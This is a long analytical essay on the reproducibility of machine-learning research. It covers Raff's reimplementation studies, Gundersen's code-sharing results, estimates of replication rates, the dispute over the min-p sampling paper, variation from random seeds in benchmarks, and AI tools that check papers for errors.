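A more basic problem with the readability score is that it partly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict. Raff based it on how many times he had to read a paper before he felt that he had implemented the whole method: once for excellent, two or three times for good, four or five for OK, and six or more for low. This is less arbitrary than a general impression, but an implementer whose attempt is failing rereads the paper more, which lowers its score. A reader doing triage can't use the score anyway, because getting it requires trying to write the program. Ratings of good and excellent have a combined likelihood ratio of 8.3, higher than the ratio for replies,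 but it would be unwise to expect as much from a first impression of clear prose.

With 26 tests, about one p-value would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if none of the features mattered. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 26, or about 0.002. At this threshold, the results for equations and tables are no longer significant, but the other eight still are: readability, emphasis on theory or experiment, algorithm difficulty, pseudocode, subject, hyperparameters, computing needs and replies.

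The paper contains a few small errors, none of which changes which results are significant. It gives 90% of 95% as 81% instead of 85.5%, and three p-values differ between the main text and the appendix, including the one for released code (0.213 and 0.184).

More importantly, Raff's likelihood ratios mostly concern whether someone can rebuild a method from its description, and only to a small degree whether the paper's claims are true. He did not record why each attempt failed, but he remembers four main reasons: unclear notation, missing steps, gradients (the derivatives that training relies on) that readers had to derive themselves, and missing hyperparameters or similar details. He rarely suspected that a result was false. He would probably have counted a well-described birdsong paper as a success even if the gain came from the extra training.

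### How long a reimplementation takes

Raff came to think that success or failure was too crude a measure. One of his successes took four and a half years of on-and-off work, and it would have counted as a failure if he had stopped after four. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2020) therefore studied how long reimplementation took. Survival analysis comes from medicine, where it models how long patients live. Here the event is a successful reimplementation instead of a death, so long survival is bad. The method treats a failed attempt like a patient who is still alive when the study ends, because the event had not happened by then but might have happened later.

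He used the Cox model, which has the form

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here λ is the rate at which unfinished papers get finished at time t, λ₀ is a baseline rate that all papers share, and the x's are the features of a paper. Each one-unit increase in a feature multiplies the rate by a constant factor, exp(β). The factor was 4.46 for excellent readability, 2.70 for good, and 0.27 for low. Raff describes excellent readability as cutting the time needed 4.46-fold, but that follows only if the rate stays constant over time.

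With all the features in one model, readability, pseudocode, difficulty and emphasis on theory or experiment were still significant. Hyperparameters (p = 0.49), equations (0.74), tables (0.86) and released code (0.18) were not. This is probably because clear papers tend to have several of these features at once, so a reader should not multiply the likelihood ratios in the table. Raff cautions that the p-values are not exact, because he had to add a penalty term to fit the model.

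A more flexible model, built from decision trees, correctly ordered pairs of papers by how long they took to reimplement about 80% of the time, against 73% for the simpler model and 50% for guessing. Its results complicated the advice on equations, because papers with none took longer than papers with a moderate number, up to about five per page. Papers with more graphs took longer. From 2005 onwards, more recent papers also took longer, although the year had not affected whether Raff succeeded. Papers with released code went faster even though he had not looked at the code. Raff suspects that he worked harder when he was confident that the result was real.

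The reimplementation times are weak data. Raff could recover them for only 90 of the 162 successes, using start dates from his reference manager and end dates from his code's GitHub history. They count calendar days, including days he spent on other things. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8, and he assigned the mean to all 93 failures. Just over half of the times in the analysis are therefore assumptions, though using the median instead gave similar results. Because all the failures share one assumed time, the model may still reflect the difference between success and failure as much as the difference between fast and slow.

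### Newer tests of the same features

Nobody seems to have repeated Raff's study with a large group of implementers. The closest attempt is *Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"* (Akella, Koop and Alhoori, 2023), which analysed 70 reports from the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, where volunteers try to reproduce conference papers. The volunteers most often said that available code and other supporting material made the work easier, and readable text also helped. Missing algorithm steps and missing details of the model's design were among the main difficulties. This fits Raff's list of reasons for failure. But all 70 reports describe successes, so they can't be used to calculate likelihood ratios.

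Akella and colleagues also conclude that correspondence with authors helps, which would support Raff's result on replies, but their evidence is thin. A program that groups words found a cluster consisting of "correspondence", "addressed", "peer-review" and "copyright". Those words seem more likely to come from the standard notice at the foot of a journal page than from volunteers describing helpful emails.

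AI agents make it possible to test some of these features on recent papers. Salunkhe and colleagues set four agents to work on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with computing resources suited to each experiment. On the group of papers that needed the most computing, the agents succeeded once in 48 attempts, yet they used only 6.2% of the computing time they had, so a lack of hardware can't explain the failures. The researchers guess that experiments that need more computing are also more complicated, which would also explain Raff's ten failures with papers that used a computing cluster.

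The same experiment lends some support to his idea about tables. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before running the full experiment. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the method without ever making this check. A paper that reports exact numbers makes the check possible, though the researchers did not count tables.

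*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the description itself. Agents wrote code for 30 papers from 2025, and a language model scored how faithfully the code followed 1,491 details in the papers. The average score was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents did best on single values such as hyperparameters and worst on experimental procedure, meaning datasets, baselines and measures of success. That order held for all 12 combinations of model and software, so whoever writes the code does seem to pick up a stated hyperparameter. The researchers also suggest that explicit pseudocode and equations helped agents with papers on language models, but they did not test this separately. They never ran the code, so a high score shows only that it matches the text.

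These comparisons are all between different papers, so a clear paper may also be better or simpler in ways that nobody recorded. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the documentation while keeping the research the same. AI agents tried to reproduce results from either a baseline version of the material or a version organised for agents. The second version raised the success rate from 80% to 85% on easy tasks and from 46% to 55% on hard ones, so better documentation can make a result easier to reproduce without making it more likely to be true.

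## Sharing code and data in 22 highly cited papers

Raff wrote his own program for every paper, so his study could not show how much released code helps people who use it. Gundersen and colleagues used released code in their study, which they posted as a preprint in December 2024 and published at the AAAI conference in April 2025. The study's success rates have since become the basis of an estimate for the whole field.

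### How the team repeated the papers

The team took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, as counted in January 2018. It dropped eight of the 30 because repeating them would have meant collecting new data or finding special hardware. It looked for the code for the other 22 through links in the papers, then through web searches and the authors' pages. Seven papers had both code and data, and 15 had only data. For two of those 15, the authors had released a compiled program, which other people can run but not read.

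For the seven papers with code, the team reran the released code and wrote any missing parts. For the other fifteen, it reimplemented the method from each paper's description and tested it on the original data. The team spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not write to the authors.

The team counted each run of one method on one dataset as an experiment, so one paper could contain as many as 68. An experiment succeeded if the repeat gave identical numbers, or different numbers that supported the same conclusion. A paper was a success if every finished experiment succeeded, a partial success if only some did, and a failure if none did. If the team finished none of a paper's experiments, it recorded "no result" for that paper.

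The team finished every experiment within the forty hours for only three papers, none of which came with code. For XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, the team had the authors' code but finished only two of the four experiments.

### Six of seven against five of fifteen

Of the seven papers with code and data, five were successes, one was a partial success and one was a failure. Of the fifteen with data only, one was a success, four were partial successes, five were failures and five gave no result. Counting partial successes, the success rate was 86% for papers with code and data and 33% for those with data only.

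Six of the 11 papers that replicated had released code, compared with one of the 11 that failed to replicate, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. That would make released code about as good a sign as a reply from the authors was in Raff's study. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 42, because only one paper with code failed to replicate.

The two success rates are just as uncertain. Their 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 49% to 97% for papers with code and data and 15% to 58% for papers with data only. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06, just above the customary threshold of 0.05. This is the probability of a split at least this uneven if code made no difference.

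The result also depends on how one counts:

| Way of counting | Code and data | Data only | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one experiment succeeded | 6 of 7 | 5 of 15 | 0.06 |
| Every finished experiment succeeded | 5 of 7 | 1 of 15 | 0.004 |
| At least one succeeded, leaving out papers with no result | 6 of 7 | 5 of 10 | 0.30 |
| At least one succeeded, treating compiled programs as code | 6 of 9 | 5 of 13 | 0.39 |

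The strict count in the second row gives the strongest evidence for sharing code, but it favours papers the team barely tested. A paper by Saad, Bovik and Charrier counts as a full success because the team finished only one of its ten experiments and got a consistent result, while the paper by Li, Niu and Xiao counts as a partial success even though the team confirmed 34 of its experiments.

All five papers with no result, in the third row, had shared only data. The team ran out of time on three of them and found the text of the other two too vague to follow. Of the data-only papers for which the team finished at least one experiment, half replicated. Much of the benefit of code may therefore have been that it let the team finish at least one experiment within 40 hours.

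Counting experiments instead of papers reverses the order. About 20 of the 45 finished experiments succeeded for papers with code (44%), against 41 of 74 for papers with data only (55%). Two papers cause this: the one by Li, Niu and Xiao, which came with data only, and the one by Peng and co-authors, which came with code but failed in all 24 finished experiments. Without them, the counts are about 20 of 21 and 7 of 28. This is a good reason to count papers, and it shows how much a single paper can matter in a sample this small.

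The sample is also unusual because all 22 papers are highly cited, with a median of 1,666 citations. Many people have used the code from such papers and may have reported its bugs. Some authors may have released their code only after the paper became popular, and a popular method probably works. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet report in *Position* that recent conference papers with code average more than twice as many citations as those without, though they note that this is only a correlation.

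### The 20 problems

The team recorded 20 types of problem, a total of 69 times. In the table below, "did not replicate" includes papers with no result.

| Source | Problem | Papers | Did not replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code for the method but not the experiments | 5 | 1 |
| Code | Part of the method missing from the code | 1 | 0 |
| Code | Poorly documented code | 1 | 0 |
| Code | Experiment set-up missing or different from the paper | 2 | 0 |
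| Code | Unclear which version of the code the authors used | 3 | 0 |
| Code | Compiled program only | 2 | 2 |
| Code | Seeds not specified | 4 | 0 |
| Paper | Ambiguous method | 5 | 3 |
| Paper | Ambiguous experiment | 7 | 5 |
| Paper | Ambiguous implementation | 12 | 7 |
| Paper | Several options for a step, with no choice stated | 2 | 1 |
| Paper | Hyperparameters online differ from those used | 1 | 0 |
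| Paper | Hyperparameters or other settings not given | 6 | 2 |
| Paper | Error in the paper | 1 | 0 |
| Data | Dataset online does not match the one described | 5 | 5 |
| Data | Unspecified subset of a dataset | 1 | 1 |
| Data | Processed data not shared | 4 | 3 |
| Data | Data split not described | 4 | 4 |
| Results | Results hard to compare | 2 | 1 |
| Resources | No access to the hardware or software | 1 | 1 |

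Gundersen and colleagues conclude that authors should document their data carefully, but that documenting code matters little if they share it. The advice about data is plausible. If the birdsong group did not say which recordings it tested on, a second team might pick harder ones and get 79% even with a good program. If the recordings online are a later version than the ones it used, nobody can tell whether a different score comes from the method or the data.

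The evidence that these data problems cause replications to fail is weaker than the table suggests. If mismatched datasets had nothing to do with replication, there would still be about a 1.8% chance that all five papers with this problem were among the 11 that failed. For the four papers with undescribed splits, the chance is 4.5%. Both figures are above 0.25%, the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests. The pattern could also arise without the data being at fault. A team has a reason to look for differences between datasets only if its numbers fail to match the paper's. And released code often shows how the data was split, so undescribed splits will turn up mostly in papers without code, which tend to fail anyway.

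The claim about code is even weaker. The team recorded poor documentation of code for only one paper. Of the seven papers whose code it could read, only one failed to replicate, so the team had little chance to identify faults in code as a cause of failure.

The same reasoning applies to the row for unspecified seeds, where all four papers replicated. The team could notice this problem only by reading the code, so a data-only paper may have had it without the team recording it. The four papers must therefore come from the seven with readable code, six of which replicated. Four papers picked at random from those seven would all be successes 43% of the time, so the row is weak evidence that leaving seeds unspecified helps replication.

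Missing hyperparameters were not associated with failure either, since four of the six papers that omitted them replicated. In Raff's study, however, papers that omitted their hyperparameters succeeded much less often than those that stated them. The results may differ because this sample is small, or because people who have a paper's code can often find the hyperparameters there.

The team also fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts success from a weighted sum of the problems. It classified 20 of the 22 papers correctly (91%), but it used 20 features, and the team fitted and tested it on the same 22 papers. With 20 features that can take any value, such a formula can fit almost any labelling of 22 papers, including one chosen by coin flips. The features here are yes-or-no, which makes the formula less flexible and may be why it got two papers wrong. Its accuracy on these papers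 is no evidence that it could classify a new paper. It also gives unspecified seeds the second-largest weight, in favour of success.

### Slips in the preprint

Readers of the December 2024 preprint could have found errors in it by comparing its tables. The main table lists the percentage of each paper's experiments that were identical, consistent or failed, along with a verdict. In five of the 22 rows, the verdict contradicts the percentages. Four papers, including XGBoost, are marked "partial success" although none of their finished experiments failed, which makes them full successes by the team's definition. The fifth, on classifying images that record many wavelengths of light, is marked "failure" although all six of its finished experiments succeeded.

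Applying the definitions to each row gives the same totals as the summary table in the preprint by Gundersen and colleagues, so the errors were in the verdicts. Counting by the verdicts would have given five successes or partial successes among the seven papers with code and data, instead of six, and a p-value of 0.17. The preprint's text also gives the data-only rate as "five out of ten", although the table has 15 such papers.

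The published version corrects the five verdicts and gives the count as "five out of 15". A few harmless slips remain. The text attributes five types of problem to the data, but the table lists four. One sentence has the team writing the methods from scratch for papers with code, which must be a slip for papers without code. The column labelled "true positive rate" gives precision, which is the proportion that failed among papers with a problem.

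### Why Raff found no effect of code

Raff did not use the released code, so his likelihood ratio of 1.2 reflects only differences between the papers themselves. Gundersen's team did use it, so their ratio of 6 combines any such differences with the practical help that code gives, and the two results can both be right. Readers who plan to run an experiment have good reason to prefer papers with code, but a link to code is only weak evidence that a paper's description is complete.

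The difference between the two results may not be statistically significant. Raff's confidence interval lies inside Gundersen's, and a test of the difference between the ratios gives a p-value of about 0.11.

The studies also set different standards. If each finished experiment in Gundersen's study counts as a claim, 5 of the 7 papers with code meet Raff's 75% threshold, but only 1 of the 15 without code (7%) does. Raff's rate was 63.5%, although he also had to write the programs himself. He chose many methods he knew well and could return to a paper for years, while Gundersen's team worked in many unfamiliar areas and stopped after 40 hours. A base rate for reimplementation therefore depends heavily on who does the work and how long they spend on it.

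Using public data made no clear difference in Raff's study either. He reproduced 138 of the 213 papers that used at least one public dataset (65%) and 24 of the 41 that used none (59%, p = 0.56). Gundersen's study offers no comparison because the team left out papers without public data.

To isolate how much code helps, researchers have to hold the paper constant and vary who gets the code. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) asked 85 teams to reproduce the numbers in one social science study, on immigration and attitudes to social policy, and randomly chose which teams received the code. Teams with the code confirmed 95.7% of the results, meaning they found the same direction and the same side of the significance threshold, while teams with only a description confirmed 89.3%. Code therefore more than halved the share of results that teams failed to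 confirm. The gap of about six points is much smaller than the 53 points in Gundersen's study, but most teams could manage this analysis without code, which left little room for improvement, and reimplementing a neural network is usually harder.

Released code can also make the paper worse. In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) argue that authors who share code can leave awkward details out of the text, and that reviewers who see the code run may not check that it does what the paper describes. Their main example is word2vec, an influential method for representing words as lists of numbers. Researchers studied and used it through the released code, and it took six years for anyone to publicly document that the code's steps differ from those in the paper. Raff and Farris suggest that without the code, failed attempts to reproduce the method would have forced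 its authors to correct the description sooner. They admit they have no good experiment to support this, and many people would have gone without a useful method in the meantime. Gundersen's study also got no result for Le and Mikolov's follow-up to word2vec, where the team tried three experiments from the text and finished none.

### Released code that does not run

The 86% success rate looks high compared with larger studies of released code. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, 2023) examined 744 papers that used machine learning, from four leading computer security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found no code for 60% of the papers, even after searching online, and 56% of the code they did find did not run. Only 20% of the repositories that Olszewski and colleagues tested gave the results in the paper, according to *Supporting Artifact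 Evaluation with LLMs* (2026). Gundersen and colleagues cite two other studies in which researchers ran released code and could repeat the results of 25% and 26% of the papers, though the first study covered only eight papers.

The studies' rules probably explain much of the difference. Olszewski's team spent at most an hour getting each program to work and trained models for no more than ten hours. Gundersen's team had 40 hours per paper, wrote missing parts itself and needed only one experiment to succeed. A reader with a free afternoon is closer to the situation of Olszewski's team, so 86% is not a good estimate of the chance that a program will reproduce the paper's table for them.

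Knowing that someone has already tried the code may be more reassuring than a link to it. Some security conferences have committees that run the programs authors submit and award badges to those that work. Olszewski and colleagues found that programs that had passed through such a committee worked more often than others. Authors choose whether to submit, though, so the committees may mostly attract code that already worked.

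Authors who can't release their code could still release the model's predictions and the short script that scores them. *Position* proposes that reviewers run such scripts, and five experienced reviewers tried two examples. The shorter script took them about five minutes and the longer one up to an hour. Running the scripts would catch scoring mistakes and misreported numbers, but reviewers still couldn't tell how the authors obtained the predictions, or even whether they are genuine.

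### Estimating replication from 2014 to 2024

Coakley and colleagues (with Gundersen among them) used the two success rates in June 2026 to estimate how many AI papers replicate. They did not repeat any experiments. For each year, they multiplied the rates by the share of empirical papers in each group:

estimate = 86% × (share with open code and data) + 33% × (share with open data only)

In 2014, 11% of papers had both open code and open data, and 57% had open data only, which gives an expected replication rate of 28%. In 2024, 64% had both and 27% had open data only, which gives a rate of 64%. The number of papers expected to replicate rose from about 305 to about 7,265, partly because the conferences published ten times as many papers.

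This calculation assumes that the rates from 22 highly cited papers hold for all papers at five conferences, and that they stayed the same for eleven years. Because the rates are fixed, the estimate can rise only through more sharing. It would miss any change in how well authors run their experiments. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain, and other reasonable choices change it a great deal:

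| Choice | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 28% | 64% |
| Lower ends of both 95% intervals | 14% | 35% |
| Upper ends of both 95% intervals | 44% | 78% |
| Only papers with open data | 42% | 70% |
| Only full successes count | 12% | 48% |

The fourth row is included because the published estimate counts all papers without open data as failures, even though nobody tested them. These papers fell from 32% of the total in 2014 to 9% in 2024, so some of the apparent improvement comes only from counting them as failures.

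Studies also define "open code" differently. Coakley and colleagues counted any paper whose text mentioned a link to code, whether or not the link worked, and found that 69% of papers had open code in 2024. Hicsonmez and colleagues checked the repositories themselves, at a partly different set of conferences, and put the share at 40% to 50%. They also found repositories that had been marked "code coming soon" for more than a year. Gundersen's team had code it could read for all seven papers in its 86% group, so that rate should not be applied to papers with broken links.

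It is also unclear whether the 86% rate would hold as sharing became normal. In 2014 only 13% of papers had open code, and the authors who shared it may have been unusually careful. Ten years later, many may have shared code because everyone around them did. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the most direct way to raise the estimate is to get code from the 27% of papers that share only data. Their formula predicts a gain of about 14 points, but this assumes that the code itself causes the higher success rate, when careful authors may simply be more likely to share it.

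## Whether a paper's numbers agree with each other

Readers who lack the code, or the time to run it, can check a paper's numbers against each other. They can compare the text with the tables, see whether a statistical test supports the claim based on it, and work out whether a gain is larger than chance would produce. The five wrong verdicts in Gundersen's preprint show that such checks can catch real errors. Whether they help a reader decide what to believe depends on how common these errors are in good papers and how much they affect the main claim.

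### The paper on min-p sampling

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then drawing one at random. The rule for drawing is called a sampler. Basic sampling draws from all the tokens, while top-p sampling draws only from the most likely ones, just enough for their probabilities to reach a set total, such as 90%. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the text becomes more varied and eventually incoherent.

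*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposes a sampler called min-p, which drops every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. In one example, the next word names what a rainbow disperses. At a temperature of 3, "light" has a probability of 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. A fraction of 0.1 sets the threshold at 3.44%, so min-p keeps only the first two words, and the probability of "light" rises to 81%. With top-p it is only 38%, because top-p keeps many unlikely words.

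Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p produces better and more varied text than other samplers. Their paper had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, which selected it for an oral presentation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) critiqued the paper in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses that critique as an example of what such a track could publish.

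### The human ratings

Nguyen and colleagues paid people to rate stories from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. The version reviewers read compared min-p only with top-p, but the data the researchers had posted online also contained ratings for basic sampling, a third of all the scores. Nguyen and colleagues added these ratings to their table after Schaeffer and colleagues pointed them out. The table has 12 comparisons (quality and diversity, at three temperatures, with a low-diversity and a high-diversity setting), and basic sampling beats min-p in four of them.

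The original paper also stated that min-p "consistently" scored higher than top-p "across all settings", and supported this with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post, also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, that the researchers pooled all the settings into a single test. A pooled test can show only that min-p scored higher on average.

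About 90% of min-p's pooled advantage over top-p came from the low-diversity settings. In the published averages, min-p beat top-p by 0.4 points in the high-diversity settings and by 3.2 in the low-diversity settings, where the researchers had set top-p to 0.1. That usually leaves one token to choose from, so the three stories top-p produced would have been nearly identical, and raters gave them about 2 out of 10 for diversity. Nguyen and colleagues told the critics that the low-diversity settings "were quite experimental".

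Schaeffer and colleagues tested the high-diversity settings separately, comparing min-p with both other samplers. Five of the 12 tests gave a p-value below 0.05. After a Bonferroni correction, only the comparison of quality scores between min-p and basic sampling at a temperature of 3 stayed significant.

Min-p had the higher average in all 12 of these comparisons, so it may have a small real advantage. We can't tell from the ratings, because everyone rated the same three stories for each setting. More raters would give a more precise measure of how much people like those three stories, but not of how good the sampler's other stories would be. The critics' p-values have this limitation as much as the original one does.

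### Tuning, win rates and popularity

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the samplers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They head the table of results with a claim of "superior performance across benchmarks and temperatures". But at the lowest temperature in that table, top-p solves 36.1% of the problems and min-p solves 35.2%, and at the highest neither solves any. Min-p clearly wins at a temperature in between, 1.5, where it solves 18.4% and top-p solves 0.7%.

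To compare the samplers after equal tuning, the critics ran 18 models with four samplers at 31 temperatures, using three seeds for each combination of settings. For each sampler, they drew a number of settings at random, kept the best score, and repeated this 150 times. The choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and top-p was best for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts were in a format meant only for Llama models, though the critics had copied it from the researchers' own notebook. With the standard format, min-p was best for two models.

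In a third test, GPT-4 Turbo judged stories from each sampler against stories from basic sampling. Nguyen and colleagues had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p. They reported the higher of two win rates for min-p, 52.01%, but the lower of two for top-p, 50.07%. They have since replaced the top-p figure with the higher one, 50.43%. The margin of error is about 3.7 points either way, so the data don't show a difference between the samplers with either top-p figure.

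The paper's last evidence for min-p was its popularity. The paper stated that more than 54,000 repositories used min-p on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that these had 1.1 million stars, which users give to projects they like. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of eight leading language-model projects and got 453,000. The min-p researchers had searched GitHub for the name "min-p", which brought up many unrelated files. They withdrew both numbers. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair, who oversees the reviews, had praised the method's adoption.

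Checking the sum does not reveal the problem with the replacement figure. Nguyen and colleagues now list 12 projects that include min-p, and the projects' stars do add up to the stated 668,000. But people gave those stars to the whole projects, most of which would be popular without min-p.

### The authors' reply

Nguyen and colleagues responded by revising their paper, including in November 2025. They no longer write that min-p scored higher "across all settings", and they describe the raters' comments as varied. Schaeffer objects that they made some of the changes after the reviews had ended, so the reviewers never assessed the new evidence.

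Nguyen and colleagues also defend their conclusion. They explain that the software in their first study applied the temperature after dropping the unlikely tokens, which weakens the effect of any sampler that drops tokens. They ran a second study with software that applies the temperature first. At a temperature of 3, in the low-diversity setting, raters gave min-p 5.80 for quality and top-p 1.23. The researchers also argue that comparing samplers at the same temperature is fair because users typically pick a temperature first.

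The critics accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, but they see little use in this because all the samplers produce better text at low ones. At a temperature of 1 in that setting, the quality scores were 7.57 for min-p and 7.43 for basic sampling, a difference well within the error. The evidence supports the narrow claim that min-p's output gets worse more slowly as the temperature rises. That would still be useful if high temperatures gave more diverse stories than people could get otherwise.

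This makes one disputed number important. In the second study, Nguyen and colleagues report a diversity score of 7.80 for min-p at a temperature of 2, the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues believe, based on the posted data, that it should be 5.80. A reader could have suspected an error from the table alone, because diversity is 1.77 points higher than quality here, while the two scores are never more than 0.73 apart in the 17 other cases. The November 2025 revision still has 7.80.

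### How far a score can move by chance

Nguyen and colleagues' best win rate, 56.5%, came from min-p at a temperature of 1.5. A second run in their appendix, with the same settings but a different seed, won 52.9%. Basic sampling at that temperature won 53.2%, so which sampler looks better depends on the seed.

The number of questions sets a limit on how precise a score can be. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

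standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error is roughly how far the score typically falls from the one the model would get on unlimited similar questions. For a score of 50% on a 30-question exam, it is √(0.25 ÷ 30), or about 9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 68%. With 500 questions, the standard error drops to 2.2 points.

Both the choice of exam questions and the randomness in the model's answers contribute to these 9 points. Suppose a model always solves 15 of the questions and never solves the other 15. It will score 50% with every seed, but it could easily score 40% or 60% on a different exam. If it instead has an even chance of solving each question, its score will vary by 9 points from seed to seed, and averaging ten runs will cut this to about 3. More seeds reduce only the randomness from the model's answers, so a small error bar from many runs on one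 short exam doesn't show that the result will carry over to another exam.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the effect of seeds by running nine models 20 times each on three maths tests. On the two short tests, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Published evaluations used anywhere from one run to 64.

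They mistakenly call this variation a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. If a model's answers to 30 questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score across seeds can't exceed 9.1 points. The 15 points are probably the gap between the best and worst seeds, which would fit a standard deviation of about 4. A reader who took the text literally would then overestimate the effect of seeds almost fourfold.

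Scores also depended on settings that papers often leave out, shifting by up to 15 points with temperature and up to 8 with top-p. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. A reader should therefore check that the researchers ran the baseline with the same software and hardware as the new method, and did not copy its score from another paper.

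Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that the gains from several recent training methods fell within the range of scores that the starting model got with different seeds. That comparison is fair for a paper that reports one run but too strict for one that averages 16, because such an average varies only a quarter as much. Their own repeated tests, which evaluated all the models in the same way, are better evidence. In those tests, reinforcement learning on top of models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason gave little or no statistically significant gain.

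### Errors in nearly every paper

The critique of min-p contains small errors of its own. Its abstract gives the number of repositories as 49,000, but the passage it quotes has 54,000. One test has a t-value of 3.13 with 52 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.0014, but the critics mark it as below 0.001. They also give one of min-p's settings as 0.01, while Nguyen's appendix has 0.1. These errors don't change the critics' conclusions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues mention a worse case, in which critics had to revise their claims about a defence against adversarial attacks after finding errors in their own experiments.

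Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) report in *To Err Is Human* that errors like these are common. They built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or text that contradicts a table, and a second copy tried to filter out false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

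To test these counts, the researchers checked 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, which gives a precision (the share of flags that are right) of 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them, which is its recall. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would have about 3.9 correctly flagged mistakes and 6.5 mistakes in total (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.6). This estimate is rough because the 316 flags came only from papers in which the checker had already found something serious, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

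Of the flagged mistakes, 54% were in mathematics. Another 9%, or about 0.4 per paper, were in tables and figures, a category that includes tables that disagree with the text.

The number of flagged mistakes per paper has also grown, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS. Longer files could explain part of the increase, since NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main file during that period, but the count also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages.

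### Which errors should count

If almost every paper contains an error, finding one does little to separate good papers from bad. Suppose half of all papers replicate and 99.2% of all papers have a flagged mistake. Then at least 98.4% of the replicating papers must have one, even if every non-replicating paper does. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 0.984, and finding a mistake lowers the chance of replication from 50% to no less than 49.6%.

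Serious mistakes could be more informative because they are rarer. Bianchi and colleagues had the checker mark mistakes that might change a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a reader. It marked at least one in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers, or about 27% overall. Judging severity is harder than finding mistakes. Among the confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as serious and the human reviewers marked 86, with 62 marked by both.

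Even a serious mistake may have little to do with a paper's main claim. The checker noticed that one paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. Both the checker and the reviewer called the error serious because it could mislead readers, but it need not affect how well the method worked.

A more useful test is to correct the error and see what happens to the main claim. The problems in the min-p paper come out very differently:

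| Problem | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|
| Ratings for basic sampling left out | Min-p loses four of 12 comparisons with basic sampling |
| Diversity score of 7.80 that may be 5.80 | The best evidence that high temperatures add diversity disappears |
| Lower of two win rates reported for top-p | Min-p's lead shrinks from 1.9 points to 1.6, both within the margin of error |
| Unfounded count of repositories | No effect on the evidence about text quality |

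Even a large error in a paper's numbers may not affect its conclusions. Two of Nguyen's appendix tables, for Llama models of different sizes, give min-p the same maths scores: 75.44 at temperature 1.5, 52.08 at 2 and 2.50 at 3. Two models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places three times, so one set is probably a copying mistake. The smaller model's scores are more likely to be wrong, because they would mean that min-p improves between temperatures 1 and 1.5, while every other sampler setting in that table gets worse. But at 1.5, another min-p setting in the same table scores 57.9%, twice top-p's best, so the claim that min-p holds up better at high temperatures doesn't depend on the suspect numbers.

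Sometimes nobody has checked how an error affects later results. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues describe one such case. An influential OpenAI paper on learning from human feedback gave a formula for how far a model's output moves when people keep only the best of several answers. Later researchers showed that the formula gives an upper limit, not the exact value. Other studies had already relied on it, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether those studies' results change.

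### Checkers that look for planted errors

AI checkers are improving quickly at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents the CRED benchmark, named for its Classification of Research Errors and Defects. The benchmark measures how many planted errors a checker finds in economics papers that evaluate policies such as taxes and subsidies. Checkers found about 30% of the errors in early 2025. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

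The 99% recall applies to papers with a single planted error. Recall falls when a paper contains several, and the checkers' stated confidence is too unreliable to show when a person needs to look. The 99% also doesn't account for false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, not on the model that later reached 99%.

A reader needs to know both a checker's recall and its precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and a checker catches 99 of them but also flags 90 of the 900 sound papers. Its recall is 99%, but nearly half of the 189 papers it flags are sound.

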